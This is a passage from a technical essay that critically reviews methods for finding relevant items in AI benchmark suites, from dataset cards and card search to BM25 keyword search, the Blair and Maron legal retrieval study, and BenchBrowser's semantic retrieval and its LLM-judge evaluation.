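In this case the card saves most of the reading, but a team with only 20 cards could read them all in an hour or two without a search engine. Better search software is more useful for choosing among the million datasets on a hub. In either case, the team can't conclude that a benchmark contains no Go just because its card doesn't mention it.

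### Better cards

A dataset card can record things that a reader could not learn from the items, such as who wrote them, how they were checked, what the licence allows and what the authors intended the scores to mean. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes a template for this kind of information, with fields that an ordinary dataset card lacks, including how to calculate and interpret the score, which similar benchmarks exist and which uses are out of scope.

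Their sample card for BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, shows why these fields are useful. It records that the authors wrote the items from hand-made templates, that paid online workers checked them, and that the benchmark covers only certain kinds of bias and only US English. Someone who read a hundred BBQ items might suspect some of this but could not be sure. However, the card has no field for how many of the 58,492 items concern each kind of bias.

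Sokol and colleagues showed sample cards to potential users and asked benchmark authors to check cards generated from their papers. The researchers report that the cards made benchmarks clearer and helped users tell similar ones apart. They also matched more than 130 benchmarks to lists of known AI risks and found many that covered bias but few that covered risks such as the effect on jobs. Cards work well for questions about whole benchmarks, such as which risks they cover.

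Writing cards by hand is slow, so Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, in *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2026), automate it. Their software works in three stages:

1. It collects the benchmark's entry in a catalogue of evaluations, its Hugging Face metadata and the paper that introduced it.
2. A language model uses this material to fill in the BenchmarkCards template.
3. Another step splits the card into short factual statements, retrieves the passages that bear on each one, and gives it a score from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (supported). Statements with low scores go back to a language model or to a person for correction.

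Hofmann and colleagues report no measurements of how well this works, but they acknowledge that the check tests whether a card's statements are true, not whether they are complete. If a source describes a benchmark as mainly English and Spanish with some questions in Portuguese, a card that lists only "Portuguese" would pass. The software also compares the card with other descriptions of the benchmark instead of with the items, so a card can pass every check and still repeat a mistake in the paper, such as omitting Go or wrongly including it.

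*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) measures a similar process. A language model read papers that introduce datasets and filled in the 30 fields of Croissant, a standard format for machine-readable dataset descriptions. Twenty-two volunteers checked the results for 102 papers, and in 83.4% of their ratings they judged the model's entry fully correct. Giving one model the whole paper in a single pass worked better than any of four systems that split the job into steps. All the systems had most trouble with long answers that draw on several parts of a paper. For 27.7% of the fields, the correct entry was a blank because the paper did not contain the information. Better extraction cannot fill those blanks, although reading the dataset itself might fill some.

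*Evaluation Cards* (2026) gets a little closer to the items. It combines automatically written benchmark cards with published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and tags each benchmark with one or more of 18 categories. Each category therefore covers at least 35 benchmarks on average, so the tags help with browsing but are far too coarse to find Go. Reuel, Chim and colleagues also found that existing documentation for the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information they looked for.

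Reuel and colleagues' hierarchy of five levels is more useful to the Go team. A family contains related benchmarks, a composite combines several benchmarks under one heading, and below these come the single benchmark, the split (a part of the benchmark, such as algebra within a mathematics test) and the metric. Each score is attached to a full path through these levels. If a coding benchmark reports Go as a separate split, the team can learn that it has Go items and how well a model did on them, which would expose the weakness hidden by the 86.5% score in the first section. This works only if someone has already split the benchmark by language. Similarly, splitting a poetry benchmark by period would not show which items are about haiku.

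### Better search over cards

Other researchers have tried to search the existing descriptions better. *DataFinder* (2023) takes a sentence about a research idea and recommends datasets for it. Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues trained its model to place such sentences close to the descriptions of suitable datasets, using 17,495 examples generated automatically from papers. They tested it on 392 queries that researchers had written from the abstracts of other papers, and counted a recommendation as correct if the paper had used that dataset.

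With full-sentence queries, 16.0% of the model's top five results were correct, compared with 4.7% for the keyword formula BM25. Google's dataset search reached 9.7% with keywords but almost zero with sentences. These figures understate the quality of the results. Half the queries had three correct datasets or fewer, so even a perfect top five could score no more than 60% on those, and a suitable dataset counted as wrong if the paper had not used it. Training on the task mattered a great deal, since a general-purpose text search model scored only 6.1%. The query's wording also mattered a great deal. When Viswanathan and colleagues removed the words for the task from keyword queries, average precision fell from 23.5 to 7.5.

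Chen and colleagues built a harder test, HuDS-Bench, with 200 requests for training data on Hugging Face. They pooled the top 20 results from 15 search systems, and a language model graded each result 0, 1 or 2 for relevance. Its grades matched a person's on 84.1% of a sample of 2,490. The main measure is NDCG at 10. In its usual form, it divides the grade of each of the first ten results by log₂(rank + 1), adds these up, and divides the total by the highest possible total, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

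| Search method | NDCG at 10 |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's full-text search | 0.244 |
| BM25 | 0.472 |
| Embeddings | 0.470 |
| BM25 and embeddings combined | 0.489 |
| Claude Code, a general software agent | 0.517 |
| AgenticDS, the system that Chen and colleagues propose | 0.615 |

This is stronger evidence about keyword search on dataset cards than Diddee and colleagues offer for calling it "brittle". The site's own search did badly, but a standard keyword formula scored almost twice as high and did as well as embeddings. Much of the problem is therefore fixable, because it comes from how the site matches and ranks results.

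AgenticDS uses a language model to turn a request into a plan that separates firm requirements from preferences. Ordinary code runs the searches and follows recorded links between datasets, models and papers. When asked for the data used to train a certain model, for example, it found three datasets whose cards never mention that model. A language model then compares each candidate with the request, using extracts from the card, metadata, links and, where available, a few sample rows. A request takes about two and a half minutes and costs about 10 cents.

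AgenticDS rejects a dataset whose metadata conflicts with a firm requirement, but treats missing information as "unknown" and keeps the dataset as a candidate. This would suit the Go team, because a benchmark whose card doesn't mention Go would stay on the list until someone examined its contents.

AgenticDS reads items only in the sample rows. Removing those rows lowered the score by just 0.017, compared with 0.149 for removing the final check. The small drop doesn't show that items matter little, because Chen and colleagues generated the requests from metadata and recorded links. HuDS-Bench therefore contains few if any requests that can be met only by reading the items, such as one for haiku in a dataset labelled "poetry". A few sample rows would also be unlikely to include a rare kind of item.

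*One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for choosing benchmarks rather than training data. It turns a plain-language request into an evaluation that is ready to run. The agent searches the descriptions of 77 benchmarks for matches, then searches Hugging Face if it finds too few. A language model also suggests benchmarks by name, each with a description of at most 20 words. The agent then downloads the data and works out which fields hold the questions and answers.

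In a test with 100 requests, One-Eval found at least one candidate benchmark for 99 and produced a complete plan for 84, typically in about 11 minutes. These figures measure whether the evaluation would run. Shen and colleagues did not test whether the chosen benchmarks suited the requests. In their example, a user asks for broad general knowledge and "some light reasoning", and the agent's suggestions include MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

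The agent can also narrow a benchmark regardless of what the user requested. Its instructions for datasets with many parts use MMLU, which has 57 subjects, as an example, and state that an evaluation normally needs all of them. For simplicity, they still tell the language model to choose the most representative part, or the first on the list if it cannot decide. A user who relied on this step could get a score that carries a broad benchmark's name but comes from a single subject.

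## Keyword search over the text of the items

Since a card can leave out what its benchmark's items test, a team might search the items themselves. A computer can compare a query with 70,000 short texts almost instantly, and nobody has to describe the items beforehand. The search can find a Go item in a benchmark whose card never mentions programming, if the item and the query share a word.

### How BM25 scores an item

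BM25, the standard keyword formula, scores every item against the query and sorts the items by score. Each query word that appears in an item adds this amount to the item's score:

rarity × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

rarity = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

- N is the number of items in the suite and n is the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more.
- tf is the number of times the word appears in this item. As tf grows, the fraction approaches 1 but never reaches it, so an item can't reach the top just by repeating a word.
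- k₁ sets how quickly repetition stops mattering. With k₁ at 1.5 and an item of average length, the fraction is 0.40 for one mention, 0.57 for two and 0.87 for ten.
- b sets how strongly the formula favours short items, in which a single mention says more about the subject. At 0, length makes no difference.

People usually set k₁ between about 1.2 and 2 and b between 0.5 and 0.8.

Suppose a team types "Go function" into a search of 10,000 items with an average length of 10 words. The search ignores capital letters, so it finds "go" in 500 items, mostly as a verb, and "function" in 1,500. The rarity of "go" is ln(9,500.5 / 500.5), or 2.94, and that of "function" is ln(8,500.5 / 1,500.5), or 1.73. With k₁ at 1.5 and b at 0.75, three invented items score as follows:

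- "Write a Go function to merge two sorted integer lists." This has 10 words, so the fraction is 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.40 for both query words. The score is 0.40 × (2.94 + 1.73) = 1.87.
- "In Go, who plays first?" This has five words, so the fraction is 1 / (1 + 1.5 × 0.625) = 0.516. Only "go" matches, and the score is 0.516 × 2.94 = 1.52.
- "Complete this code: func Max(a, b int) int {" Neither query word appears, so the score is 0.

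The code to complete is the start of a function in Go, so the team would want that item. But it ranks below the question about the board game and every other item that contains "go" or "function", which is at least 1,500 items. If the team had typed only "Go", the board game question would also have scored higher than the request to merge two lists, 1.52 to 1.18, because it is shorter.

### Why the words fail to match

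The most basic problem with keyword search is that an item can test a skill without naming it. The unfinished function does this, as do the MathQA item that requires solving two quadratic equations and the WinoGrande item about the roof and the fence. Test writers have little reason to name the skill, and sometimes naming it would give away the method.

This problem is worst for abstract queries. For example, a question about which assumption an argument depends on can test critical thinking, but it probably contains neither "critical" nor "thinking". A search for those words may instead return a physics question about a critical temperature and a story that describes what a character is thinking.

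Even when an item names its subject, its author and the searcher may use different words. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas, including text editing and recipes. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 20%. They estimate that a system which recognises only its designer's favourite word would fail 80–90% of the time in many common situations. Each person's own choice of words also varies. In one of the group's experiments, students wrote instructions for correcting a text, and when the same kind of correction came up twice, they used the same verb only 34% of the time.

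Synonyms help, but they worsen another problem, which is that a word can have more than one meaning. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that in the same research, even 20 synonyms for a command raised the chance of a match only to about 80%. In an application with 25 commands, two people who used the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time. The Go team already has this problem with its first keyword, and would have it again with Rust, Java or Python, because those words also mean corrosion, an island and a snake.

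These percentages apply to naming a thing with a single term. A query usually has several words and an item may have dozens, so a search over items should fail less often. It is hard to know how much less often without a test in which somebody looks for the items the search missed.

### What the lawyers missed

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, ran such a test on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that lawyers had assembled to defend a company in a lawsuit. The lawyers searched them with STAIRS, an IBM program that finds documents containing given words or combinations of words.

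Two of the lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into queries. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many new searches as they liked. Searching for a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, the minimum the lawyers said they needed for the defence.

Blair and Maron then measured precision and recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Average precision was 79%, but average recall was 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one request reached the 75% that the lawyers believed they had achieved on every request.

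The paper's summary gives recall as "less than 20 percent", but the average in its results is 20.0%. The difference hardly matters, because 20% is an upper estimate. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be very large. Blair and Maron instead sampled groups of documents where they expected to find ones the searches had missed. If a query required four words, for example, they looked at documents that contained three of them but not the fourth. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing which documents their own searches had found. The estimate omits any relevant documents outside the sampled groups, and counting them would lower recall further.

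The missed documents used other words. For a request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" and several names. Other documents called it an "incident", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and people who might have been to blame were especially likely to use these euphemisms. The minutes of one meeting began "We all know why we're here". Another search, for "steel quantity", missed documents that gave only the numbers of girders, beams and frames.

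Searching with more terms turned up more relevant documents, but there was no obvious point to stop. For one request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more that led to further relevant documents. They spent over 40 hours looking for other names for a device called "trap correction". They found four, including "Roman circle method" and "air truck", and stopped only because they ran out of time.

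The lawyers' overconfidence is understandable, since about four in five of the documents they received were relevant and they couldn't see what the search had missed. Blair borrows a term from the information scientist Don Swanson and calls this the "fallacy of abundance", in which people who find plenty on a subject assume that little remains hidden. A team that sees 15 good Go items among its first 20 results could make the same mistake.

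### Replies to the legal study

In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), Salton, a leading researcher on text search, argued that the STAIRS result was typical of working systems and even rather good. He pointed out that Blair and Maron recommended having people assign subject terms to documents but had not compared that method with searching the full text. He cited two earlier studies that tested searches using such terms.

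| Collection | What the search matched | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40,000 legal documents (STAIRS) | Words in the full text | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 44,000 aerospace documents (NASA) | Words in titles and abstracts | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| The same NASA documents | Subject terms chosen by experts | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Over 700,000 medical documents (Medlars), average search | Subject terms chosen by experts | 0.58 | 0.50 |
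| The same Medlars documents, narrow searches | Subject terms chosen by experts | 0.19 | 0.80 |

The narrow Medlars searches performed almost exactly like STAIRS, although experts had indexed every document. The NASA study compared indexing with plain word matching on the same collection, and word matching had the higher recall. Salton also used that study against Blair and Maron's claim that recall falls as collections grow, since its collection was about the same size as the STAIRS collection but recall was very different. He thought the type of query and the similarity of the documents to one another probably mattered more than size.

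Blair replied ten years later that recall figures from different studies may not be comparable, because an evaluator who makes little effort to find missed documents will find few and so report high recall. This is a serious objection to comparing 20% with 78%, but a weaker one to the comparison within the NASA study. Salton seems to be right that Blair and Maron did not show human indexing to be better. But his reply does not solve the problem of the lawyers, who needed 75% recall and wrongly believed they had it. Reading everything is also imperfect, but Grossman and Cormack expect a single expert reader to achieve recall of about 65%, more than three times what the lawyers got.

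### How far test items resemble legal documents

The collection was similar in size to a modern benchmark suite, but the 20% figure shouldn't be applied to benchmarks, because the texts and the search method differ.

Some of the differences make benchmark items easier to search. People wrote the legal documents for colleagues who already knew the background, while a test item usually has to make sense to a model that has seen nothing else, so it is unlikely to leave its subject unstated. The legal documents also all concerned one dispute, so the same technical words appeared everywhere, whereas a suite that covers law, chemistry and cookery is easier to divide by vocabulary.

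Short texts, however, are easier for a keyword search to miss. The legal documents averaged about 10,000 characters, while many test items are only a sentence or two. The word "accident" has many chances to appear in a long report on an accident, but the searcher's word may have only one chance to appear in a short item.

BM25 also avoids one weakness of the STAIRS queries, which often required several words at once. Blair and Maron suppose that a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each useful word, and that each word has a 70% chance of appearing in a relevant document. They calculate that a query requiring five such words will find 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the relevant documents. BM25 doesn't exclude an item for lacking a word, but it does rank the item lower, and a team that reads only the first 20 results will miss an item ranked 900th.

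### BM25 on benchmark items

Diddee and colleagues tested BM25 on benchmark items as a baseline for BenchBrowser. The use cases were 58 topics, such as law, 50 skills, such as creative writing, and 50 applications, such as tips for winter gardening. For each use case, they took three sets of 20 items: a random sample, the top results from BM25, and the top results from a plain semantic search. The semantic search compares the embedding of the use case as written with the embeddings of the items, whereas BenchBrowser rewrites the query first. The table shows precision at 20, the share of the 20 items that an LLM judge considered relevant.

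| Use cases | Random choice | BM25 | Plain semantic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.304 | 0.529 | 0.763 |
| Skills | 0.310 | 0.654 | 0.768 |
| Applications | 0.045 | 0.320 | 0.572 |

Semantic search performed best in all three groups. BM25 still achieved about half of semantic search's improvement over random choice for topics and applications, and three quarters of it for skills. All these figures were measured after a language model removed items it considered off-topic, so they describe each search combined with the filter.

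The random scores for topics and skills are surprisingly high. Diddee and colleagues searched for topics only among the items of MMLU and BIG-bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. If those items were spread evenly over the 58 topics, about 1.7% of random items would belong to any given topic, but the judge accepted 30.4%. This is probably mainly because the standard of relevance is loose. "Partially relevant" items count, and for that label a correct answer need only "somewhat imply" that the model can help with the user's topic or skill, so almost any hard question counts as evidence of critical thinking.

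The 0.654 for skills is weak evidence that BM25 can handle abstract queries, because randomly chosen items would get nearly half that score. The applications are a better test because few items qualify by chance. Out of 20 results, about one was acceptable with random choice, six with BM25 and eleven with semantic search.

Diddee and colleagues also report a stricter measure for topics, which counts only items from the test set written for that topic. Random choice scored 0.029, BM25 0.191 and semantic search 0.350. They call this recall and define it as the share of the test set that the search returned, but with 20 results recall could not exceed 0.20, because even the smallest MMLU subjects have 100 questions. The scores make more sense as the share of results that came from the right test set. If so, BM25 did more than six times as well as random choice, compared with less than twice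 as well by the judge's labels. This measure is too harsh, though, because it counts a college chemistry question as a miss for high-school chemistry.

The comparison is also a little unfair to keyword search as people use it, because BM25 received each use case only once, as written. Someone looking for gardening items would soon try "frost", "soil" and "pruning". Even so, BM25 fell well behind on items, though it had matched embeddings in Chen and colleagues' test on dataset cards. A likely reason is that people write cards to describe a dataset, often in the words a searcher would use, but write items to pose a problem.

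### When keywords are enough

Keyword search works best when an item has to state what the team is looking for. If a correct answer must be in JSON, the item normally has to include that instruction. The same goes for YAML, Markdown or a word limit. A search for "JSON" will also return items that merely supply data in that format, but those are easy to reject, and few relevant items will lack the word.

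Programming languages are nearly as easy. A request for a Go function must name Go unless something else in the item, such as code for the model to complete, makes the language clear. The instruction in the HumanEval item about close numbers, for example, doesn't mention Python. For items like this, the team can search for strings typical of the language's code. Many Go programs have "package main" at the top, and it appears almost nowhere else. A search for "func" would have found the unfinished function that scored zero, along with some code in Swift. A keyword search that accepted only items naming the required language, genre or format was enough for Diddee and colleagues to check the broad pattern of the gaps they had found with BenchBrowser.

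Names of people, places and organisations are good keywords too, but in a quiz the name may be the answer. One question in the trivia benchmark TriviaQA is who invaded Europe from Mongolia and Turkey, beginning in the 13th century. A search of the questions for "Mongols" would miss it, but a search for any word starting with "mongol" would find it. Searching the expected answers along with the questions also helps.

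After any of these searches, the team can use Blair and Maron's method to look for relevant items it missed. In the earlier example, a random sample of 300 unread items had a 47% chance of containing none of the 25 relevant ones. Suppose 20 of the 25 are among 1,500 unread items that contain "function" but not "Go". A sample of 300 from that group would miss all 20 only about 1% of the time. It could not include the other five, which contain neither word, so the team should treat the resulting recall as an upper estimate.

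## Semantic retrieval over items: how BenchBrowser works and how well it finds relevant items

Keyword search gave the unfinished Go function a score of zero because the item contained neither word of the query. Semantic retrieval compares texts by meaning, so it can find an item that shares no words with the query. Diddee and colleagues built BenchBrowser, which searches about 70,000 benchmark items this way.

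### Embeddings and nearest neighbours

An embedding model turns a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. After training, the model gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, even if they use different words. Search tools usually measure how close two lists a and b are by the cosine of the angle between them:

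cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

A cosine of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and lower values mean that the texts have less in common.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for programming and one for board games. (In a real embedding, a single number rarely has such a clear meaning.) The query "Go function" might become (0.9, 0.2). Two of the invented items from the previous section might compare with it as follows:

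- "func Max(a, b int) int {" becomes (0.8, 0.1), and its cosine with the query is 0.996.
- "In Go, who plays first?" becomes (0.1, 0.9), and its cosine with the query is 0.32.

BM25 ranked these two items the other way round.

Nearest-neighbour search compares the query with every item and returns the k closest. The tool's developers embed the items once and store the results, so each search embeds only the query. If each embedding has 4,000 numbers, comparing a query with 70,000 items takes about 280 million multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

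The search always returns k items, even if the suite contains nothing relevant. It can also give too little weight to a decisive word, because an embedding summarises a whole text. For example, a search for "Write a Go function to merge two sorted lists" might well rank an item that asks for the same function in Python above a Go item about network servers.

### One query through BenchBrowser

Diddee and colleagues illustrate their method with the use case "understanding geopolitical tensions in Southeast Asia". BenchBrowser handles it in five steps:

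1. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, writes three short test questions on the subject. Its instructions allow different formats, so one question asks for a discussion, one is multiple choice and one has a blank to fill in.
2. An embedding model called bge-en-icl embeds each question. The "icl" stands for in-context learning, which means that the model also receives a few examples of the task. There are five, each pairing a use case with a suitable item. One pairs "Star Gazing" with the statement that the Big Dipper is a constellation.
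3. Faiss, an open-source library for nearest-neighbour search, finds the k items closest to each of the three questions.
4. The tool puts the three sets of results together, sorts them by similarity and keeps the top k.
5. GPT-5 mini rates each remaining item as relevant, possibly relevant or not relevant to the original use case, and the tool drops the clearly unrelated ones.

The merging step does not reserve places for each question's results. If the multiple-choice question about the South China Sea closely resembles many items, its results can push out everything found with the other two questions, and the user loses the variety that three questions should bring. Taking results from each question in turn would prevent this but would also let in weaker matches.

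The filter is deliberately loose because Diddee and colleagues want to leave the final decision about relevance to the user. It would let through 47.8% of randomly chosen items for topics and 39.6% for skills, but only 5.1% for applications, which are more specific. It removes about 3% of the items BenchBrowser retrieves for topics, 7% for skills and 31% for applications. For broad use cases, then, the quality of the results depends almost entirely on the search.

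### Four forms of the query

Diddee and colleagues tried three ways of rewriting a use case and compared them with searching for the use case as typed. For the Southeast Asia query, the embedding model received the following texts:

| Query form | What the model embeds |
|---|---|
| Original | The use case as typed |
| Rephrased | Three narrower phrases, about disputes in the South China Sea, the diplomacy of ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states), and competition between the US and China |
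| Invented items | Three test questions, for example on what contributes most to territorial disputes in the South China Sea |
| Shorthand | "geopolitical_analysis & southeast_asia & international_relations" |

An invented item can work better than a description because an embedding reflects a text's form and detail as well as its subject. The typed use case is a short phrase about understanding something, while a real item is a question, perhaps with four options, about a particular treaty or dispute. An invented question has the same form and the same sort of detail as a real one. Its answer can be wrong or missing because the tool only uses the invented question to find similar real items.

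This method is well suited to finding the WinoGrande item about the roof and the fence. The phrase "pronoun resolution" has little in common with a sentence about James sliding down from a roof. But if GPT-5 mini wrote a question about a trophy that doesn't fit into a suitcase, that question's embedding would probably be much closer to the WinoGrande item's than the phrase's embedding is.

However, three questions can cover only part of a broad subject. Those for Southeast Asia concern strategic rivalry, the South China Sea and ASEAN. A user might consider an item about dams on the Mekong or fighting in Myanmar just as relevant, but it would appear in the results only if it were close to one of those questions. Running several narrower searches could reduce the risk of missing such items.

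Shorthand changes the items as well as the query. It gives each item a label with the main skill the item requires and up to three keywords, and the search compares these labels instead of the original texts. The MathQA item with two quadratic equations becomes "equation_solving & quadratic_equations & solution_id", which includes a word that the item lacks. Diddee and colleagues chose 5,000 items, some typical and some unusual, and had GPT-5 mini label them. They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on these examples and used it to label the whole database.

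### How much rewriting helps

The next table gives precision at 20 for each form of the query, again with GPT-5 mini as the judge and partially relevant items counted as successes.

| Query form | Topics | Skills | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.572 |
| Rephrased | 0.812 | 0.775 | 0.563 |
| Shorthand | 0.884 | 0.815 | 0.572 |
| Invented items | 0.890 | 0.837 | 0.560 |

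Compared with the original query, invented items raise the number of acceptable results for topics from about 15 in 20 to nearly 18. For skills they add between one and two, and for applications they make no real difference. Diddee and colleagues report gains of more than ten points over the simpler methods, in which they include the original query. Only shorthand and invented items beat the original query by that much, and only for topics. Before filtering, when results are judged by the filter's looser standard, the gain for skills almost disappears (0.923 for the original query and 0.926 for invented items).

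Diddee and colleagues suggest that applications are difficult because they combine several requirements, such as a subject, a type of user and a format, and benchmarks may contain few items that meet them all. If a database holds only eight items about winter gardening, no query can find twenty. But the invented questions could also leave out part of the request. For "studying for the SAT", an American university entrance exam, a model might write three algebra questions unrelated to planning how to study. The precision figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

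Another problem is that GPT-5 mini writes the questions, filters the results and grades what is left. It may favour items that resemble its own questions, which would exaggerate the benefit of inventing them. Human raters saw only the results retrieved with the invented questions, so their ratings can't be used to check whether those results were better than the original query's.

Diddee and colleagues chose invented items over shorthand after two further tests. In the first, models' scores on the retrieved items correlated best with their scores on the full test sets when the search used invented items. In the second, the researchers took up to 80 results from each search method and pooled the items that the judge accepted. Searches with invented items had the most top results in that pool.

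### The choice of embedding model

Semantic search depends heavily on the model that makes the embeddings. Diddee and colleagues compared five set-ups on the topics, using the original queries:

| Model | Precision at 20 | Reported "recall" | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base | 0.208 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| bge-large | 0.332 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| llm-embedder | 0.488 | 0.012 | 0.03 |
| bge-en-icl | 0.694 | 0.218 | 1.04 |
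| bge-reranker | 0.664 | 0.176 | 14.03 |

The reranker is slow because it reads the query and an item together instead of embedding them separately. On these figures, bge-en-icl is the best choice, since it is the most accurate and still takes only about a second.

The low scores of the other embedding models are suspicious, however. In the main experiment, randomly chosen items scored 0.304 for precision and 0.029 for "recall" on topics. Both bge-base and bge-large scored only 0.004 for "recall", and bge-base was also below random choice for precision. The two experiments evidently differed, because the original query with bge-en-icl scored 0.694 in one and 0.763 in the other. Searching the full database instead of the smaller one used for topics would lower the random scores, but a widely used embedding model should still do much better than chance at finding chemistry questions. A fault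 in the set-up seems more likely than such a large difference in quality, so bge-en-icl's real advantage may be smaller.

### Speed and cost

A search on the public website took 5.28 seconds on average across 210 requests, none of which failed. The median was 4.47 seconds and the slowest request took 9.68. On average, writing the invented questions took 1.67 seconds, making the embeddings took 0.99, and scoring the samples took 0.59. The rest was overhead, such as network traffic. These times are for a service that is already running, and the first search after an idle period may take longer.

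The raters in the human study had about 8.5 seconds for each judgment, so BenchBrowser can search the database in less time than a person takes to judge one item. The user still has to read the results, but at that pace 20 items take under three minutes.

Embedding the items is also cheap. The website uses an outside service that charges one cent per million tokens, or pieces of words. At an average of 1,000 tokens per item, a high estimate for short questions, embedding all 70,000 items would cost about 70 cents. Having three people read every item for a single use case would cost $10,000 or more.

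### Whether people agree with the judge

People rated the 20 items BenchBrowser returned for each of 71 use cases. The table compares their mean ratings with the judge's, counting relevant as 1, partially relevant as 0.5 and irrelevant as 0. It also gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if people and the judge put the items in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Use cases | People | LLM judge | Rank correlation |
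|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Skills | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Applications | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Use cases with a dedicated benchmark (known validation) | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| New ideas from practitioners | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The first three rows overstate how well the tool works, because people saw only the ten use cases in each group that the judge scored highest. The 0.74 for applications therefore describes only the top fifth of them. The last row is more informative, because people rated all 21 of the practitioners' ideas, none of which came from a benchmark. A mean of 0.70 is respectable for requests as specific as Matplotlib charts for research papers, and the judge's mean is close to it.

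The known-validation set, with use cases such as riddles or estimating calories from descriptions of meals, is the clear exception. Diddee and colleagues trace the 0.30 gap to six use cases in which people's mean rating was 0.40 to 0.75 below the judge's. As with the use case about underlying concepts, they think annotators read the shortened descriptions too narrowly and rejected suitable items.

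This explains only part of the gap. An average gap of 0.30 across 20 use cases totals 6.0, and the six use cases with gaps of 0.40 to 0.75 account for 2.4 to 4.5 of that. The other 14 must therefore have averaged a gap of 0.11 to 0.26, so the judge was noticeably more generous than people on those too.

It is also unclear whether the annotators were at fault. The judge's instructions contain only the use case and the item, so it had no more background than they did. When a request was vague, the judge accepted more items and the annotators accepted fewer. The question about the origin of mitochondria, which the search returned for "underlying concept", is a poor match even for the original benchmark's aim of finding what unites seemingly unrelated things. Users of a search tool often type short, vague requests, so the judge's leniency on such requests is a practical problem.

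How Diddee and colleagues selected these queries may also have widened the gap. They wrote five descriptions of each use case, ran a search with each, and gave annotators the results of the one with high precision according to the judge. Some of those high scores will have come from the judge's errors, so the annotators' scores would tend to be lower even if the judge's were accurate on average.

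For the practitioners' ideas, the judge's average rating was within 0.03 of people's, but the rank correlation across items was only 0.27. An average can be right when the individual ratings are wrong, if the errors cancel out. The judge can therefore give a fair idea of how good a set of results is while being a poor guide to which items in it are good. The low correlation matters less for topics, because people rated nearly everything relevant, which left little to rank.

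Diddee and colleagues also graded the results with a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its grades correlated with GPT-5 mini's at 0.63 across items, and the two models' precision at 20 for whole use cases correlated at 0.80. Gemini was stricter, labelling about 49% of items relevant compared with GPT-5 mini's 57%. The agreement shows that the results don't depend on the quirks of one model, but both models could be too lenient in the same way. On the known-validation set, GPT-5 mini's grades correlated more strongly with Gemini's (0.55) than with people's (0.34). Both are small models from 2025, and a newer model might come closer to human ratings.

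### What the recall figure measures

All these ratings cover only items that the search returned. For topics, Diddee and colleagues also report a "recall" of 0.423 for BenchBrowser with invented items. Their printed formula divides by the size of the topic's own test set, so with 20 results the figure could not exceed 0.20, as the previous section noted. For professional law, which has 1,534 questions, the limit would be 0.013.

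The three invented questions can't account for the high figure. They could bring in up to 60 items before merging, but the original query, a single text, scored 0.350.

The result for random choice suggests what happened. A random 20 of the 28,000 items in this test would contain, on average, 20/28,000 of any test set, or 0.0007. The reported score is 0.029, about 40 times as high. Dividing by the number of results fits much better:

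- If the items are spread over 58 topics, a random item has about a 1/58 chance of coming from the right test set, which gives a score of 0.017.
- If the calculation covers only the items left after filtering, about half of the random ones, and all the right items survive, the score is about 0.017 / 0.478, or 0.036.

The reported 0.029 lies between these values, so Diddee and colleagues seem to have divided by k, or by the number of results left after filtering, which would make the figure a strict form of precision. Another measure in the same appendix, based on pooled results, does divide by k.

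On this reading, eight or nine of BenchBrowser's 20 results came from exactly the right test set, compared with seven for the original query. Apart from the filter, this improvement doesn't depend on the judge's relevance ratings, so it supports the claim that invented items help with topic searches.

However, it leaves recall unknown. If 8.5 of 20 results come from a test set of 100 questions, the search has found 8.5% of the set, and for law it has found about 0.6%. These percentages are low mainly because the user asked for only 20 results. Someone looking for a gap needs to know how many relevant items they would still be missing after reading 100 or 1,000 results, which the experiment doesn't measure.

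Diddee and colleagues could estimate BenchBrowser's recall with data they already have. MMLU's virology test has 166 questions. They could search for "virology", request 166 results, then 500 and then 1,000, and count how many of the test's questions appear each time. This would understate recall for a user who also wanted virology questions from other tests, but it would show whether a long list includes nearly all of the test's questions or still misses many.

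The other experiments do not measure how many relevant items the search missed. The pool of accepted results contains only items that at least one method found, and several methods use the same embedding model, so they could all miss the same items. Random choice scores 0.702 for topics on NDCG, the ranking measure described in the section on dataset cards. A score that high suggests that Diddee and colleagues compared each list with the best ordering of the same results, in which case NDCG does not account for items the search missed.

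BenchBrowser measures how precision changes as k grows. For topics and skills, precision stays roughly level, which suggests that there are many more relevant items beyond the first 20. For applications it falls, either because the search has already found all the relevant items or because it has trouble finding the rest.

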